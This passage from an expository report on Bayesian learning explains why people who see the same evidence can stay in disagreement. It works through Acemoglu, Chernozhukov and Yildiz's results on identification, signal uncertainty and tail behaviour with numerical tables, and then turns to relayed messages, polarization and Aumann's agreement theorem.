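For a factor of 1.2, an observation points towards the truth 6 times out of 11 and away from it the other 5. On average, eleven observations therefore produce a surplus of one pointing towards the truth, and a surplus of 29 takes 319 observations. When the effect is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number in the last column.

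### Correlated evidence and changing quantities

The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent, given the hypothesis. Suppose instead that they are reports with normally distributed errors, and that any two errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the reports rely on some of the same data. Then n reports carry as much information as

n / (1 + 0.2 × (n − 1))

independent ones. Eight reports are worth 3.3, and no number of them is worth more than 5.

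If the average report on its own favors the hypothesis by a factor of 2, eight independent reports give a combined ratio of 256. Eight correlated reports give only about 10, which leaves Ann at 0.99 and Ben at 0.53. Even an unlimited number of correlated reports gives at most 2⁵ = 32, which leaves Ann at 0.997 and Ben at 0.78, so they never come within 0.05 of each other. They would agree sooner if both mistook the reports for independent, but they could easily agree on the wrong hypothesis if the shared error were large.

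Suppose Ann and Ben estimate a quantity that moves up or down at random each month, and each month they see the same noisy measurement of it. The best way to update their estimates is a method called a Kalman filter. If the typical monthly change is a tenth of the typical measurement error, the filter eventually moves the estimate about 9.5% of the way towards the new measurement each month.

If Ann and Ben agree about the size of the changes and the errors, the gap between their estimates also shrinks by 9.5% a month. After 30 months 5% of it is left, compared with 24% for a fixed quantity if they had started equally uncertain. Change makes priors matter less because old information loses its value, including the information behind the priors. But neither ever becomes certain, and their estimates always have a standard deviation about 0.3 times that of the measurement errors.

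Disagreement about how the quantity changes is harder to remove. Suppose Ann is certain that it also rises by an average of 0.05 measurement errors a month, and Ben is certain that it falls by the same amount. Each new measurement narrows the gap between their estimates, but their different assumptions widen it again each month. The gap between their forecasts settles at about one measurement error, ten times the monthly difference between their trends.

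If each gave some weight to the other's trend, a long series would show which was right, as long as the trend did not change. When conditions change from time to time, there may be little evidence about each new set. Suppose the coin is replaced after every ten tosses. Ann is certain that 90% of the coins are heads-heavy, and Ben is certain that only 10% are. Their forecasts draw together as they watch each coin, but return to 0.7 and 0.3 on the first toss of the next one, so even almost weak merging fails. To avoid this, they would have to treat the share of heads-heavy coins as unknown and learn it from one coin to the next, and a thousand tosses would involve only 100 coins.

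## Why predicting alike is not agreeing on the hypothesis

People often follow data to learn about something the data never show directly. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, give the example of the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. People wanted to know whether the weapons existed, not how often reports about them would appear. Experts with the same information still disagreed, presumably because those who believed the weapons existed dismissed contrary reports from inspectors and journalists as biased.

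Acemoglu and colleagues model this kind of disagreement in the revised 2016 version of the paper. In the simplest case there are two states, A and B, and two signals, a and b. Suppose a subsidy raises investment in state A and has no effect in state B. Each signal is the result of a study, which finds either an effect (a) or none (b). Ann and Ben read the same endless series of studies. They both believe that, given the state, the results are independent and a's make up some fixed share of them in the long run.

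Each person has a prior over the state, π_A or π_B, and a distribution over the share of a's in each state, with density f_A or f_B. In the usual model of learning, each distribution puts all its probability on a single number, so people know exactly how often a's appear in each state. The coin example that opened the report was of this kind, and Savage's theorem applies to it.

### What known likelihoods imply

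Suppose Ann is certain that, as with the original coin, a's appear 75% of the time in state A and 25% of the time in state B. If she then sees 600 a's in 1,000 signals, the surplus of 200 a's over other signals multiplies her odds on A by 3 to the power 200, or roughly 10 to the power 95.

But Ann would expect about 750 a's in state A and about 250 in state B. The probability of exactly 600 is roughly 1 in 10²⁵ in state A and 1 in 10¹²⁰ in state B. Since she considers nothing else possible, she becomes practically certain of A and attributes the shortfall of 150 a's to chance.

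Even a small surplus of one signal shifts Ann's odds greatly. If 510 of 1,000 signals are a's, her odds on A rise by a factor of 3 to the power 20, about 3.5 billion, and if 490 are a's, her odds on B rise by the same factor. Most people would conclude from either result that the signals are useless. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, describes the case where every signal is an a. With each further a, someone who reasons like Ann becomes more confident that only 75% of later signals will be a's.

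An earlier section described similar failures in people whose models leave out the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues add that such models are simplifications, since few people are certain that the share is either 75% or 25%. Replacing small probabilities with zero is harmless only if people respond to very small probabilities in much the same way as to zero. Checking whether they do requires starting with a model that doesn't contain the zeros.

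### When more of the same evidence counts for less

Without the zeros, Ann must consider it possible, though unlikely, that a's are more common in state B than in state A. Acemoglu and colleagues give two examples to answer the objection that people usually know at least which state a signal favors, and that more a's should therefore never make A less probable.

In the first, a university president has to decide on a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The head of the department tells her that one journal publishes only exceptional work and another only minor contributions. The candidate has three papers in each, and the president approves the promotion. Two more papers in the better journal would make her more enthusiastic, but 2,000 more would make her start to doubt what the department head told her about the journal.

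In the other example, a country may have a covert nuclear weapons programme. Nuclear residue at one site is strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites would seem conclusive. But if inspectors find it everywhere they look, they will suspect that the measurements are wrong, or that the instruments are reacting to another compound or to the local geography.

Suppose a working detector finds residue at half of all sites in a country with a programme, and at 1% of sites in a country without one. The detector has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, in which case it finds residue everywhere. An inspector starts at even odds on whether the country has a programme, and every site tested shows residue.

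| Sites tested, all with residue | Likelihood ratio for a programme | Probability of a programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 1,238 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.915 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.502 |

Even in a country with a programme, a working detector would find residue at twenty sites in a row only about once in a million attempts. A fault is therefore about a hundred times as probable an explanation for the readings. Since a faulty detector gives the same readings whether or not there is a programme, the inspector's probability that there is one stays almost exactly at its prior value.

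Ann could react the same way to the 600 a's. Suppose she had given a probability of just 1% to the signals being uninformative, with every share of a's equally likely in both states. The same data would then have left her probability for A unchanged, instead of multiplying her odds by 3^200.

### What an endless series of signals can settle

Acemoglu and colleagues assume full support instead of known likelihoods. Full support means that agents don't rule out any signal frequency in advance under any state. More exactly, f_A and f_B are continuous, finite and above zero at every frequency from 0 to 1. Ann can still consider some frequencies far more likely than others.

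Suppose k of the first n signals are a's. If Ann knew that the share of a's was p, she would give this particular sequence the probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Since she doesn't know p, she averages over its possible values, using her density for each state:

P(data | A) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) f_A(p) dp

P(data | B) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) f_B(p) dp

Her posterior depends on the ratio of these two integrals, which doesn't change if one divides both by ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dp. After the division, each integral is a weighted average of the density, with most of the weight on shares near k/n. With 600 a's in 1,000 signals, almost all the weight lies within 0.05 of 0.6. With 60,000 in 100,000, it lies within 0.005. As the data accumulate, the two averages approach f_A(ρ) and f_B(ρ), where ρ is the share of a's in the long run. Bayes' rule then gives the result that the paper calls Lemma 1:

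final probability of A = 1 / (1 + (π_B / π_A) × f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ))

Under full support the density ratio is positive and finite, so the final probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Ann can therefore be sure in advance that she will never become certain of the state.

Ann learns nothing from the order of the signals, because she takes them to be independent given the state and the share. So she learns exactly as much from the whole infinite series as she would from a single message reporting ρ. In the coin example, the evidence kept growing with every toss. Here the signals mostly help Ann estimate ρ, and once she knows it fairly precisely, further signals barely change her probability for the state.

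Suppose Ann and Ben both start at even odds on whether the subsidy works. They agree about state A, where both use the density 3p², so that on average they expect 75% of studies to find an effect. Ann's density for state B is 3(1 − p)², with an average of 25%. Ben suspects that many studies would find an effect even if there were none. His density for state B is 6p(1 − p), with an average of 50%. (These densities fall to zero at shares of exactly 0 or 1, which makes no difference here.)

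Suppose that two thirds of the studies find an effect. For Ann, f_A is 4/3 and f_B is 1/3 at that share, so the ratio is 1/4 and her final probability for A is 0.8. For Ben, both densities are 4/3, so the ratio is 1 and his probability for A stays at 0.5.

| Studies | Studies that find an effect | Ann's probability of A | Ben's probability of A | Ann's forecast for the next study | Ben's forecast for the next study |
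|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.619 | 0.643 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.778 | 0.500 | 0.663 | 0.662 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.798 | 0.500 | 0.6664 | 0.6661 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.7998 | 0.500 | 0.66664 | 0.66661 |

The forecasts in the last two columns are probabilities that the next study will find an effect. At the start, Ann and Ben agreed about the subsidy and disagreed about the next study. After 300 studies, they agree about the next study but disagree about the subsidy, and no number of further studies will change that.

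When the long-run share is between 0 and 1, their final probabilities are equal only if the share is exactly one third, and both assign probability zero to that value. So before reading any studies, each is certain that they will end up disagreeing. Each also expects to end up closer to the truth than the other, because each trusts their own view of how studies behave in state B.

In the 2006 version, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two people can both be certain that shared data will widen the gap between their probabilities. This happens for some priors whenever the two people's density ratios differ by at least some fixed amount at every share.

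Disagreement can also last when two people interpret the studies identically. Suppose Ben adopts Ann's densities, but she starts at 0.9 and he at 0.1. A long-run share of two thirds multiplies both their odds by 4, moving Ann to 0.97 and Ben to 0.31. The gap in their log-odds stays constant, as it did with the coin, but here the evidence multiplies the odds by only 4 in total, which isn't enough to overcome Ben's prior.

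This result does not require full support. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that two possible shares are enough if both can occur in either state. Suppose Ann and Ben think the share of a's is either 70% or 30%, and that it is 70% with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B. If it turns out to be 70%, the odds on A rise by a factor of 9 and no further. Someone who started with a probability of 0.1 for A ends at 0.5.

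### Why the forecasts merge anyway

This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Ann's and Ben's densities, averaged over the two states, are both positive at every share between 0 and 1. Ann and Ben therefore agree on which sequences of signals are possible, so absolute continuity holds in both directions and their forecasts merge. But the theorem covers only events that the signals eventually settle, and the signals never settle whether the subsidy works.

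The missing condition is identification, meaning that the signals' long-run frequencies are enough to tell which state is true. Liang explains the problem using Doob's theorem on learning, which requires that different values of the unknown quantity give the signals different distributions. The share of a's meets this requirement, so Ann and Ben both learn it. The combination of state and share doesn't, because "the subsidy works and two thirds of studies find an effect" and "it doesn't work and two thirds of studies find an effect" give the signals the same distribution. The data can rule out every other share, but how people divide their probability between these two possibilities depends on their priors.

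To settle the question, Ann and Ben would need a different kind of evidence. They could find out how often similar studies report an effect for a subsidy known not to work, just as inspectors could test their detector in a country known to have no weapons programme. This would give them direct evidence about the share in state B.

The same problem can arise when people start from a common prior. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies people who learn about a yes-or-no question from messages passed through a chain of others, as in the game of telephone. At each step, a "yes" may turn into a "no" or the reverse.

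Suppose each step in a chain changes "yes" to "no" 10% of the time, and "no" to "yes" equally often. After ten steps, 55.4% of the messages are "yes" if the truth is yes, and 44.6% are "yes" if the truth is no. A listener who knows the error rates can work out the truth from enough independent chains, but the number of chains needed grows exponentially with their length. At these rates, adding twenty steps multiplies that number by about 7,500.

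If the listener is unsure of the error rates, they may be unable to learn the truth from any number of chains. Suppose that at each step "no" turns into "yes" 12.4% of the time and "yes" into "no" 7.6% of the time. Then 55.4% of the messages are "yes" when the truth is no, the same share as when the truth is yes and both rates are 10%. With chains of thirty steps, a much smaller difference between the rates, 10.02% and 9.98%, has the same effect.

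Jackson and colleagues prove that if listeners are even slightly uncertain about the relative error rates, the amount they can learn from infinitely many sources falls to zero as the chains get longer. Listeners at different distances from the sources also end up with different probabilities, even though they share a prior and none has a mistaken model. Fixing this requires removing the errors or teaching people how common they are, since adding more sources does not help.

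### Certain of opposite states

In the subsidy example, neither person could ever be certain of the state. Agreement can also fail when both people's models do identify the state. Suppose each person considers only certain shares possible in each state, and no share possible in both states. Acemoglu and colleagues show in their Theorem 6 that each person is then certain of learning the state. But the two people may still disagree if they consider different ranges of shares possible.

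Suppose Ann thinks a's make up at least 75% of the signals in state A and at most 25% in state B. Ben has the same view of state A, but thinks a's make up at most 0.1% of the signals in state B. The share of a's then settles at 20%. This is within Ann's range for B, so she becomes certain that the state is B.

Ben considered a 20% share of a's impossible in either state, so he compares the best-fitting version he allows of each, 75% for A and 0.1% for B. Each a favors A by a factor of 750, while each b favors B by a factor of only about 4. In every 100 signals, the 20 a's therefore outweigh the 80 b's. Ben's odds on A rise by a factor of more than 2 billion, and he becomes certain of A. Unlike in the subsidy example, their forecasts also stay apart, because Ann puts the probability that the next signal is an a at 0.2 and Ben puts it at 0.75.

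Ben comes to believe that the state is A whenever the long-run share is above about 17.3%. If the share is between 17.3% and 25%, he and Ann end up certain of opposite states, he of A and she of B. If Ann considers all shares up to 25% equally likely in state B, her probability of this disagreement given B is 31%. Ben gives it probability zero, because every share he considers possible would lead them both to the same conclusion.

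Under some technical assumptions, Theorem 6 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for both people to be certain to agree. For every share that one person considers possible in a given state, the closest share that the other considers possible in any state must belong to that same state. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Berk's result about models that leave out the truth. So people who consider the same shares possible in each state are certain to agree, however differently they weight those shares.

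The example is a version of one in the paper, which shows how extreme Ben's view has to be. Let q be the smallest share of b's that he considers possible in state B, which was 0.999 above. The share of a's at which he switches from B to A is

log(4q) / log(3q / (1 − q))

Disagreement is possible only if this falls below 25%, the largest share of a's that Ann considers possible in state B. That happens only when q exceeds about 0.9878. If Ben allowed for a share of a's as high as 2% in state B, he and Ann would be certain to agree, although her range would still be far wider than his.

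In the 2006 version, Acemoglu and colleagues stated that two people are certain to agree if both are sure that a's are the majority in state A and b's are the majority in state B. Ann and Ben are both sure of this in the example, but they can still end up certain of opposite states. The claim needs a further condition, for instance that neither person rules out any share on the correct side of one half.

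## Large disagreement from very small uncertainty about signals

In the subsidy example, Ann and Ben were quite unsure how often studies would find an effect, so their lasting disagreement was perhaps unsurprising. Suppose instead that they are nearly sure how the signals behave in each state. Each is then nearly sure of learning the state, so it seems they will nearly agree. If so, a common prior would be a reasonable approximation for people with long shared experience.

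Acemoglu and colleagues show that, however precisely two people know the signal frequencies in a model, a tiny amount of added uncertainty can make both almost certain that their opinions will end up far apart.

### Two narrow bands

There are again two states, A and B, and two signals, a and b. Ann is 99% sure that the signals are informative. If they are, she expects a's to make up between 75.5% and 76.5% of the signals in state A, and between 23.5% and 24.5% in state B. She puts a 1% chance on the signals being uninformative, in which case every share of a's is equally likely in both states. Ben believes the same about the signals, except that his ranges are 73.5% to 74.5% in state A and 25.5% to 26.5% in state B. Ann's prior for A is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/3.

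Call an a in state A or a b in state B a correct signal. Each person's density for the share of correct signals is then

f(p) = ε + (1 − ε)/λ inside the band, and ε outside it,

where ε is the probability that the signals are uninformative and λ is the width of the band. Both are 0.01 here, so the density is 99.01 inside the band and 0.01 outside.

By Lemma 1 from the previous section, a person's final odds depend on their prior and on the ratio of their two densities at the long-run share. Suppose 76% of the signals are a's. Ann's density at that share is 99.01 for state A and 0.01 for state B, so her odds on A rise by a factor of 9,901. For Ben, 76% lies outside both bands, so his density is 0.01 for either state and he ends up back at his prior odds.

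| Long-run share of a's | Ann's final probability of A | Ben's final probability of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.0002 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| 26% | 0.667 | 0.00005 | 0.67 |
| 74% | 0.667 | 0.9998 | 0.33 |
| 76% | 0.99995 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| any share outside all four bands | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.33 |

At every possible share, at least one of them fails to learn the state, and the gap is never much below 1/3. Ann is about 99% sure that the share will fall in one of her own bands, where she learns the state and Ben does not. She thinks there is only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that it will fall in one of Ben's. Ben assigns the same probabilities with the roles reversed, so each is almost certain that they will learn the state and the other will not.

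Both also expect the evidence to increase their disagreement. If the state is A, which Ann considers 2/3 likely, she will end near 1 while Ben stays at 1/3, a gap of 2/3. If it is B, she will end near 0, a gap of 1/3. Her expected gap is close to 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, compared with 1/3 before the first signal. Ben calculates the same figure, and both become exact as ε and λ go to zero.

Even if they agree about the state at first, both starting at probability 1/2, each is almost sure that one of them will become nearly certain while the other stays at 1/2.

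Ann and Ben would have agreed if each had been certain how accurate the signals were. Suppose Ann is certain that exactly 76% of signals are correct and Ben is certain that exactly 74% are. If 76% of the signals are a's, Ben attributes the extra two points to chance. Since 76% is much closer to the 74% he expects in state A than to the 26% he expects in state B, he becomes certain of A, as Ann does. If he instead has a 1% doubt about the signals, he can also explain the extra a's by supposing that the share of correct signals isn't 74%, and in a long enough series that explanation becomes more probable than chance.

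We can make ε, λ and the distance between the two people's bands as small as we like, so that both people are almost certain that very nearly 75% of signals are correct. If they were certain that exactly 75% were correct, they would be sure to agree. But the gaps in the table stay close to 1/3 and 2/3.

### Why learning is robust and agreement is not

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the example to any finite number of states and signals. They consider a sequence of models, numbered m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. As m grows, each person's distribution for the signal frequencies in each state concentrates around a fixed value.

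Theorem 1 shows that if a person expects different frequencies in different states, their probability of becoming nearly certain of the true state approaches 1 as m grows, whatever the shape of the distributions.

To see why, suppose the state is A. In Ann's eyes, the evidence fails to favor A over B by a factor of at least 1,000 only at shares where her density for A is less than 1,000 times her density for B. The total probability she gives these shares in state A is therefore less than 1,000 times what she gives them in state B. As m grows, the probability she gives in state B to shares near the one she expects in state A goes to zero, and so does 1,000 times that probability. The probability she gives in state A to shares further away also goes to zero.

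This argument compares two of Ann's own distributions. Whether she expects agreement also depends on how Ben will react to the shares she considers likely, which the argument does not restrict. Theorem 2 uses this freedom to show that, for any frequencies Ann and Ben might expect, even identical ones, there is a sequence of models in which the uncertainty vanishes and each person's probability of a gap above some fixed size approaches 1. If their priors for the state also differ, for large enough m the gap exceeds a fixed size at every long-run frequency.

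The proof generalizes the bands by giving each person a small region of likely frequencies for each state, with no overlap between any of the regions. Each person spreads a little probability evenly over all other frequencies. As m grows, the regions shrink towards the expected frequencies, always fast enough to stay separate.

One might object to how Ben treats the evidence. He is nearly certain of A when 74% of the signals are a's but undecided when 76% are. The inspector in the previous section had good reason to become suspicious when every site showed residue, but it is hard to see why two extra percentage points should have that effect.

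Theorem 3 shows that agreement can also fail in models where a higher share of a's never makes anyone think A less probable. In one such model, Ann expects a share of 76% in state A and 26% in state B, while Ben expects 74% and 24%. Ann becomes nearly certain of A when the share is above 75.5% and nearly certain of B when it is below 26.5%. Ben's thresholds are 73.5% and 24.5%. Each keeps their prior when the share is between their two thresholds.

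If the state is A, Ann expects the share to be above both people's upper thresholds, so both learn the truth. If it is B, she expects a share of 26%, which convinces her but leaves Ben at his prior. She therefore expects lasting disagreement only in state B, to which she gives probability 1/3. Ben expects it only in state A, to which he also gives 1/3. Both now consider agreement more likely than not, but the chance of disagreement does not shrink as the uncertainty about signals shrinks.

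### What convinces the other person

In these constructions, Ben's interpretation of the evidence changes abruptly at particular shares, and these shares move closer to the one Ann expects as the uncertainty shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues next rule out such cases by requiring uniform convergence. The ratio of Ben's density for state B to his density for state A must converge to its limit so that the largest difference between them, over a neighborhood of the share that Ann expects in state A, goes to zero. In the band example, the ratio tends to 1 at each fixed share, but for every m there is a band nearby where it is almost zero, so the convergence is not uniform.

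Under uniform convergence, Theorem 4 gives a simple test of whether disagreement vanishes along with the uncertainty. Ann is almost sure what share she will see in state A, and almost sure that it will convince her of A. So she expects agreement if the same share would also convince Ben, which requires the limit of his ratio at that share to be zero. If the limit is zero for both people and every pair of states, the disagreement vanishes. If it is never zero, each person's probability of a lasting gap approaches 1 as the uncertainty shrinks.

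The test can mislead in either direction when convergence is not uniform. Suppose Ann and Ben have identical bands whose position shifts slightly as m grows. They agree because they have the same model of the signals, even though the ratio tends to 1 at every share, which would suggest disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues also construct a case where two people disagree even though the ratio tends to zero at every share above one half, which would suggest agreement. They disagree because each person's band has a narrow zone on either side in which that person considers the signals uninformative, and the share that the other expects always falls in this zone.

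### Thin tails and fat tails

When we apply this test to more ordinary distributions, the answer depends on their tails, meaning how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. Suppose each person thinks that

share of correct signals = expected share + η/m

where η is a random error with a density f that is symmetric around zero. A larger m means smaller errors and therefore less uncertainty.

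Suppose Ann expects 90% of the signals to be a's in state A, while Ben expects 60% in state A and 40% in state B. If 90% of the signals turn out to be a's, Ben was off by 0.3 if the state is A and by 0.5 if it is B. His density ratio is f(0.5m)/f(0.3m). As m grows, both errors become very improbable, and the ratio's limit depends on whether the larger one becomes improbable faster.

If the errors have a normal distribution, the ratio is e^(−0.08m²), which soon becomes negligible as m grows. If f is instead proportional to |η|^(−α), as with the Pareto distribution, the ratio is (0.5/0.3)^(−α) for every m. With α = 2, an error of 0.5 has 36% of the density of an error of 0.3, no matter how improbable both are.

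The table shows how confident Ben becomes of state A if he starts at 1/2 and sees a long-run share of 90%.

| Typical size of the errors (1/m) | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| 0.10 | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| 0.05 | above 0.9999 | 0.982 | 0.735 |
| 0.02 | above 0.9999 | 0.99995 | 0.735 |

Ann sees exactly the share she expected and becomes almost certain of A. As the uncertainty shrinks, Ben also becomes almost certain of A if the errors are normal or exponential, but with Pareto errors his probability of A stays at 0.735, about 0.26 below Ann's.

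For two people who start at 1/2 and have Pareto errors, the final gap at a share that one of them expects is approximately

x^(−α) / (x^(−α) + y^(−α))

where y is the difference between their expected shares and x is the sum of those shares minus 1. For expected shares of 0.9 and 0.6, x is 0.5 and y is 0.3, which gives 0.26. For 0.75 and 0.70, x is 0.45 and y is 0.05, and the gap is only about 0.01.

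More generally, lasting disagreement arises when f(mx)/f(m) tends to a positive number for every positive x, which means that the tails behave like a power of the error. Mathematicians call such tails regularly varying, and the Pareto and t-distributions have them. Disagreement vanishes when the ratio tends to zero for every x above 1, as it does for the normal, exponential and log-normal distributions. (The 2016 paper contains two slips here. Its introduction lists the log-normal among the power-like distributions, and a summary list reverses the two conclusions, but the derivation is clear.)

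The classification applies only to the limit, which the log-normal approaches slowly. If Ben's errors had standard log-normal tails, he would reach only about 0.92 when 1/m is 0.01, and 0.97 when 1/m is 0.001.

Power-like tails can arise in ordinary situations. A person who thinks the errors are normal but is unsure of their standard deviation may well end up with a t-distribution. This person would take a surprising share as a sign that the errors are larger than expected, which would make the share weaker evidence about the state. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that people who assume thin tails use the data only to learn about the state, while people who assume fat tails also use it to learn about their model.

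A person whose beliefs about signal accuracy have fat tails can also become less confident of A when a larger share of the signals are a's. If they expect 75% of signals to be correct and α is 2, they become nearly certain of A when 75% of the signals are a's, but give A a probability of only 0.9 when all of them are.

Fat tails produce large disagreement only between people who already expect quite different frequencies. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom (α = 6) leaves a gap of about 0.04 when the expected shares are 0.9 and 0.6, and about two in a million when they are 0.75 and 0.70. With expected shares of 0.76 and 0.74, as in the band example, Pareto errors with α = 2 leave a gap of only 0.0016, while the bands leave a gap of between 1/3 and 2/3. Acemoglu and colleagues prove in a 2008 working version that the final gap vanishes as the two expected shares approach each other,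 if the density ratios converge uniformly to a continuous limit.

### Agreement in the medium run

All these results concern the limit as the number of signals goes to infinity. The next table tracks Ann's and Ben's beliefs through the band example, with ε and λ again at 0.01, when 76% of the signals are a's at each stage.

| Signals | Ann's probability of A | Ben's probability of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
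| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 5,000 | 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 | 0.9999 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

After 25 signals, the observed share is uncertain by about nine percentage points, so it fits Ben's band as well as Ann's. Both see that it is far too high for state B, so they agree. After 10,000 signals, the uncertainty is less than half a point, and Ben can tell that the share is outside his band. He starts to abandon the conclusion he had held with great confidence for thousands of observations.

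Theorem 5 generalizes this pattern. Suppose two people would be sure to agree if they were certain of the frequencies they expect. Then for any tolerance and any number N, small enough uncertainty about those frequencies guarantees a stretch of N observations during which both are almost sure that their probabilities differ by less than the tolerance.

The proof uses only two facts. First, when the frequencies are known, the expected gap goes to zero, so it is small after some fixed number of signals. Second, for any fixed number of signals, the expected gap with a little uncertainty is close to the expected gap with none. A stretch of N observations contains only finitely many dates, so one sufficiently small amount of uncertainty keeps the two expected gaps close at every date in the stretch.

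The agreement can also end early. In a numerical example with ε = λ = 1/m and priors of 2/3 and 1/3, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the expected gap first falls and later rises towards 5/9. Even when m is about 1,000, so that people know the frequencies to about three digits, the gap starts to rise rapidly after around 30 observations.

How long agreement lasts depends heavily on how far apart the expected shares are. We can estimate how many signals Ben must see before he thinks the signals are as likely to be uninformative as the share is to be in his band for state A. With ε and λ at 0.001, he must see about 40 if he expects a share of 60% and the actual share is 90%, but about 11,000 if he expects 74% and the actual share is 76%.

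Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that economists could use a common prior as an approximation in this middle period. For many questions, this period may be the only one that matters, since people rarely see thousands of independent signals from an unchanging process.

### How much the construction assumes

Theorem 2 establishes that some small change to a model breaks agreement, not that every small change does. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that disagreement in the band example requires both some uncertainty about the signals and different expected shares. If Ann and Ben had the same bands, both would be nearly sure of learning the state together, even with different priors for it. So the result refutes the general claim that a little uncertainty about signals has little effect on agreement, but it doesn't show that people who are nearly sure about their evidence will usually disagree.

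The example also requires Ben to give Ann's view of the signals hardly any credit. The model assumes that each person knows the other's prior and distributions, so Ben knows that Ann expects 76%, but he treats this share as no more likely in state A than any other share outside his band. Suppose he mixes 1% of Ann's distribution into his own, much like the pooling of priors in an earlier section. At a share of 76%, his density is then about 1 for state A and still 0.01 for state B. His odds on A rise by a factor of 100, and his final probability of A is 0.98 instead of 0.33. If ε and λ shrink while the 1% stays fixed, his probability gets even closer to Ann's.

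For disagreement, then, each person's confidence in their own narrow band must grow while the weight they put on the other's band goes to zero. This is a demanding assumption about people who know that someone equally well informed expects something slightly different. But it is compatible with Bayes' rule, and Theorem 2 is about what that rule allows.

The disagreement also depends on one unknown frequency governing the whole series, so that the uncertainty never averages out. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which every signal comes from a new source drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows. It compares a learner who sees which source produced each signal with one who sees only the signals.

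Suppose that 10% of sources always report the state correctly and the other 90% toss a fair coin. Someone who can tell which sources are reliable needs only one report from them, and has a 99% chance of getting it within 44 signals. Someone who can't tell knows only that 55% of signals are correct, and needs about 540 signals before the majority has a 99% chance of being right. More signals can still bring that chance as close to 100% as they like.

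Immorlica and colleagues prove that someone who can't identify the sources needs at most a limited multiple of the data needed by someone who can. If the average source differs from an uninformative one by ε, on a suitable measure, this multiple is at most of order 1/ε. The theorem covers two states and two signals, and it assumes that no source points in the wrong direction. Without that assumption, half the sources could always report the true state and half the false one. The signals would then split evenly in both states, and someone who couldn't identify the sources would learn nothing.

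So Ann and Ben can still come to agree about the subsidy if they doubt individual studies, provided they know how common unreliable studies are. Doubts about the literature as a whole, such as a suspicion that journals prefer studies that find an effect, can prevent agreement, because more studies from the same journals do not remove those doubts.

### Small uncertainty with a common prior

Ann and Ben disagree in the band example because they have different views of the signals. In the 2016 paper, each person expects to learn and thinks the other's model is wrong. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with their own study of relayed messages, in which the listeners share a prior.

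The longer the chain, the less uncertainty about the relay these listeners can tolerate. At the 10% error rates used earlier, the share of "yes" messages differs between the two states by about 11 percentage points after ten steps, but by only 0.12 points after thirty. Uncertainty about the error rates does no harm if it moves the expected share by much less than this difference. A small enough uncertainty therefore leaves learning almost intact for a chain of any fixed length, in line with Theorem 1, but no amount of uncertainty is small enough for chains of every length.

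Jackson and colleagues also describe a partial remedy. A listener who knows how far each message has travelled can compare messages from different distances. Their formulas imply that, if a message's content doesn't affect its chance of being passed on, the share of "yes" messages falls with distance when the truth is "yes" and rises when it is "no". In the previous section, 10% error rates in a "yes" state and rates of 12.4% and 7.6% in a "no" state both produced about 55% "yes" messages after ten steps. One step later, the share falls to about 54% in the "yes" state and rises to about 57% in the "no" state. With enough messages from both distances, the listener could tell the two cases apart.

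### Moving apart on several questions at once

In the examples so far, people disagree about the state because they are unsure how the signals work. Danenberg (2025) points out in *Bayesian Polarization* that the 2016 paper is about the size of the disagreement, not its direction, and asks when shared evidence can push two people in opposite directions on every question they consider.

Suppose the best answer to each of two policy questions is either liberal or conservative. Ann gives probability 3/8 to both answers being liberal, 1/8 to both being conservative, and 1/4 to each of the mixed cases. Ben's probabilities are the same with liberal and conservative exchanged. They then learn that the two answers match, but not whether they are liberal or conservative. On each question, Ann's probability for the liberal answer rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while Ben's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Although they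 agree completely about what the evidence means, more evidence of the same kind will not bring their probabilities closer together.

Danenberg notes that such a lasting division again requires a failure of identification, even though neither person here is uncertain about how the signals depend on the state.

There are also limits to how far Bayesians can move apart. When Ann learns that the answers match, her probability that both are conservative rises from 1/8 to 1/4, even though she now considers a conservative answer less likely on each question. Ben's also rises, from 3/8 to 3/4. Danenberg proves that no single shared signal can drive two people apart on all questions and all such combinations of answers at once. Surveys usually cover one issue at a time, so they can record a growing division without showing whether the two sides have also moved apart on the combinations.

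## Whether exchanging opinions closes the gap

So far Ann and Ben have learned only from the evidence, but people also learn from each other's conclusions. If Ann respects Ben's judgement, his disagreement should itself make her less confident. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make this point in a passage of *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Econlib quotes. They argue that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so people who know each other's opinions should not keep disagreeing merely because they have seen different things.

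### Aumann's theorem

Cowen and Hanson rely on a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if their information is very different. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann notes that two people who trust each other can reach common knowledge by telling each other their probabilities.

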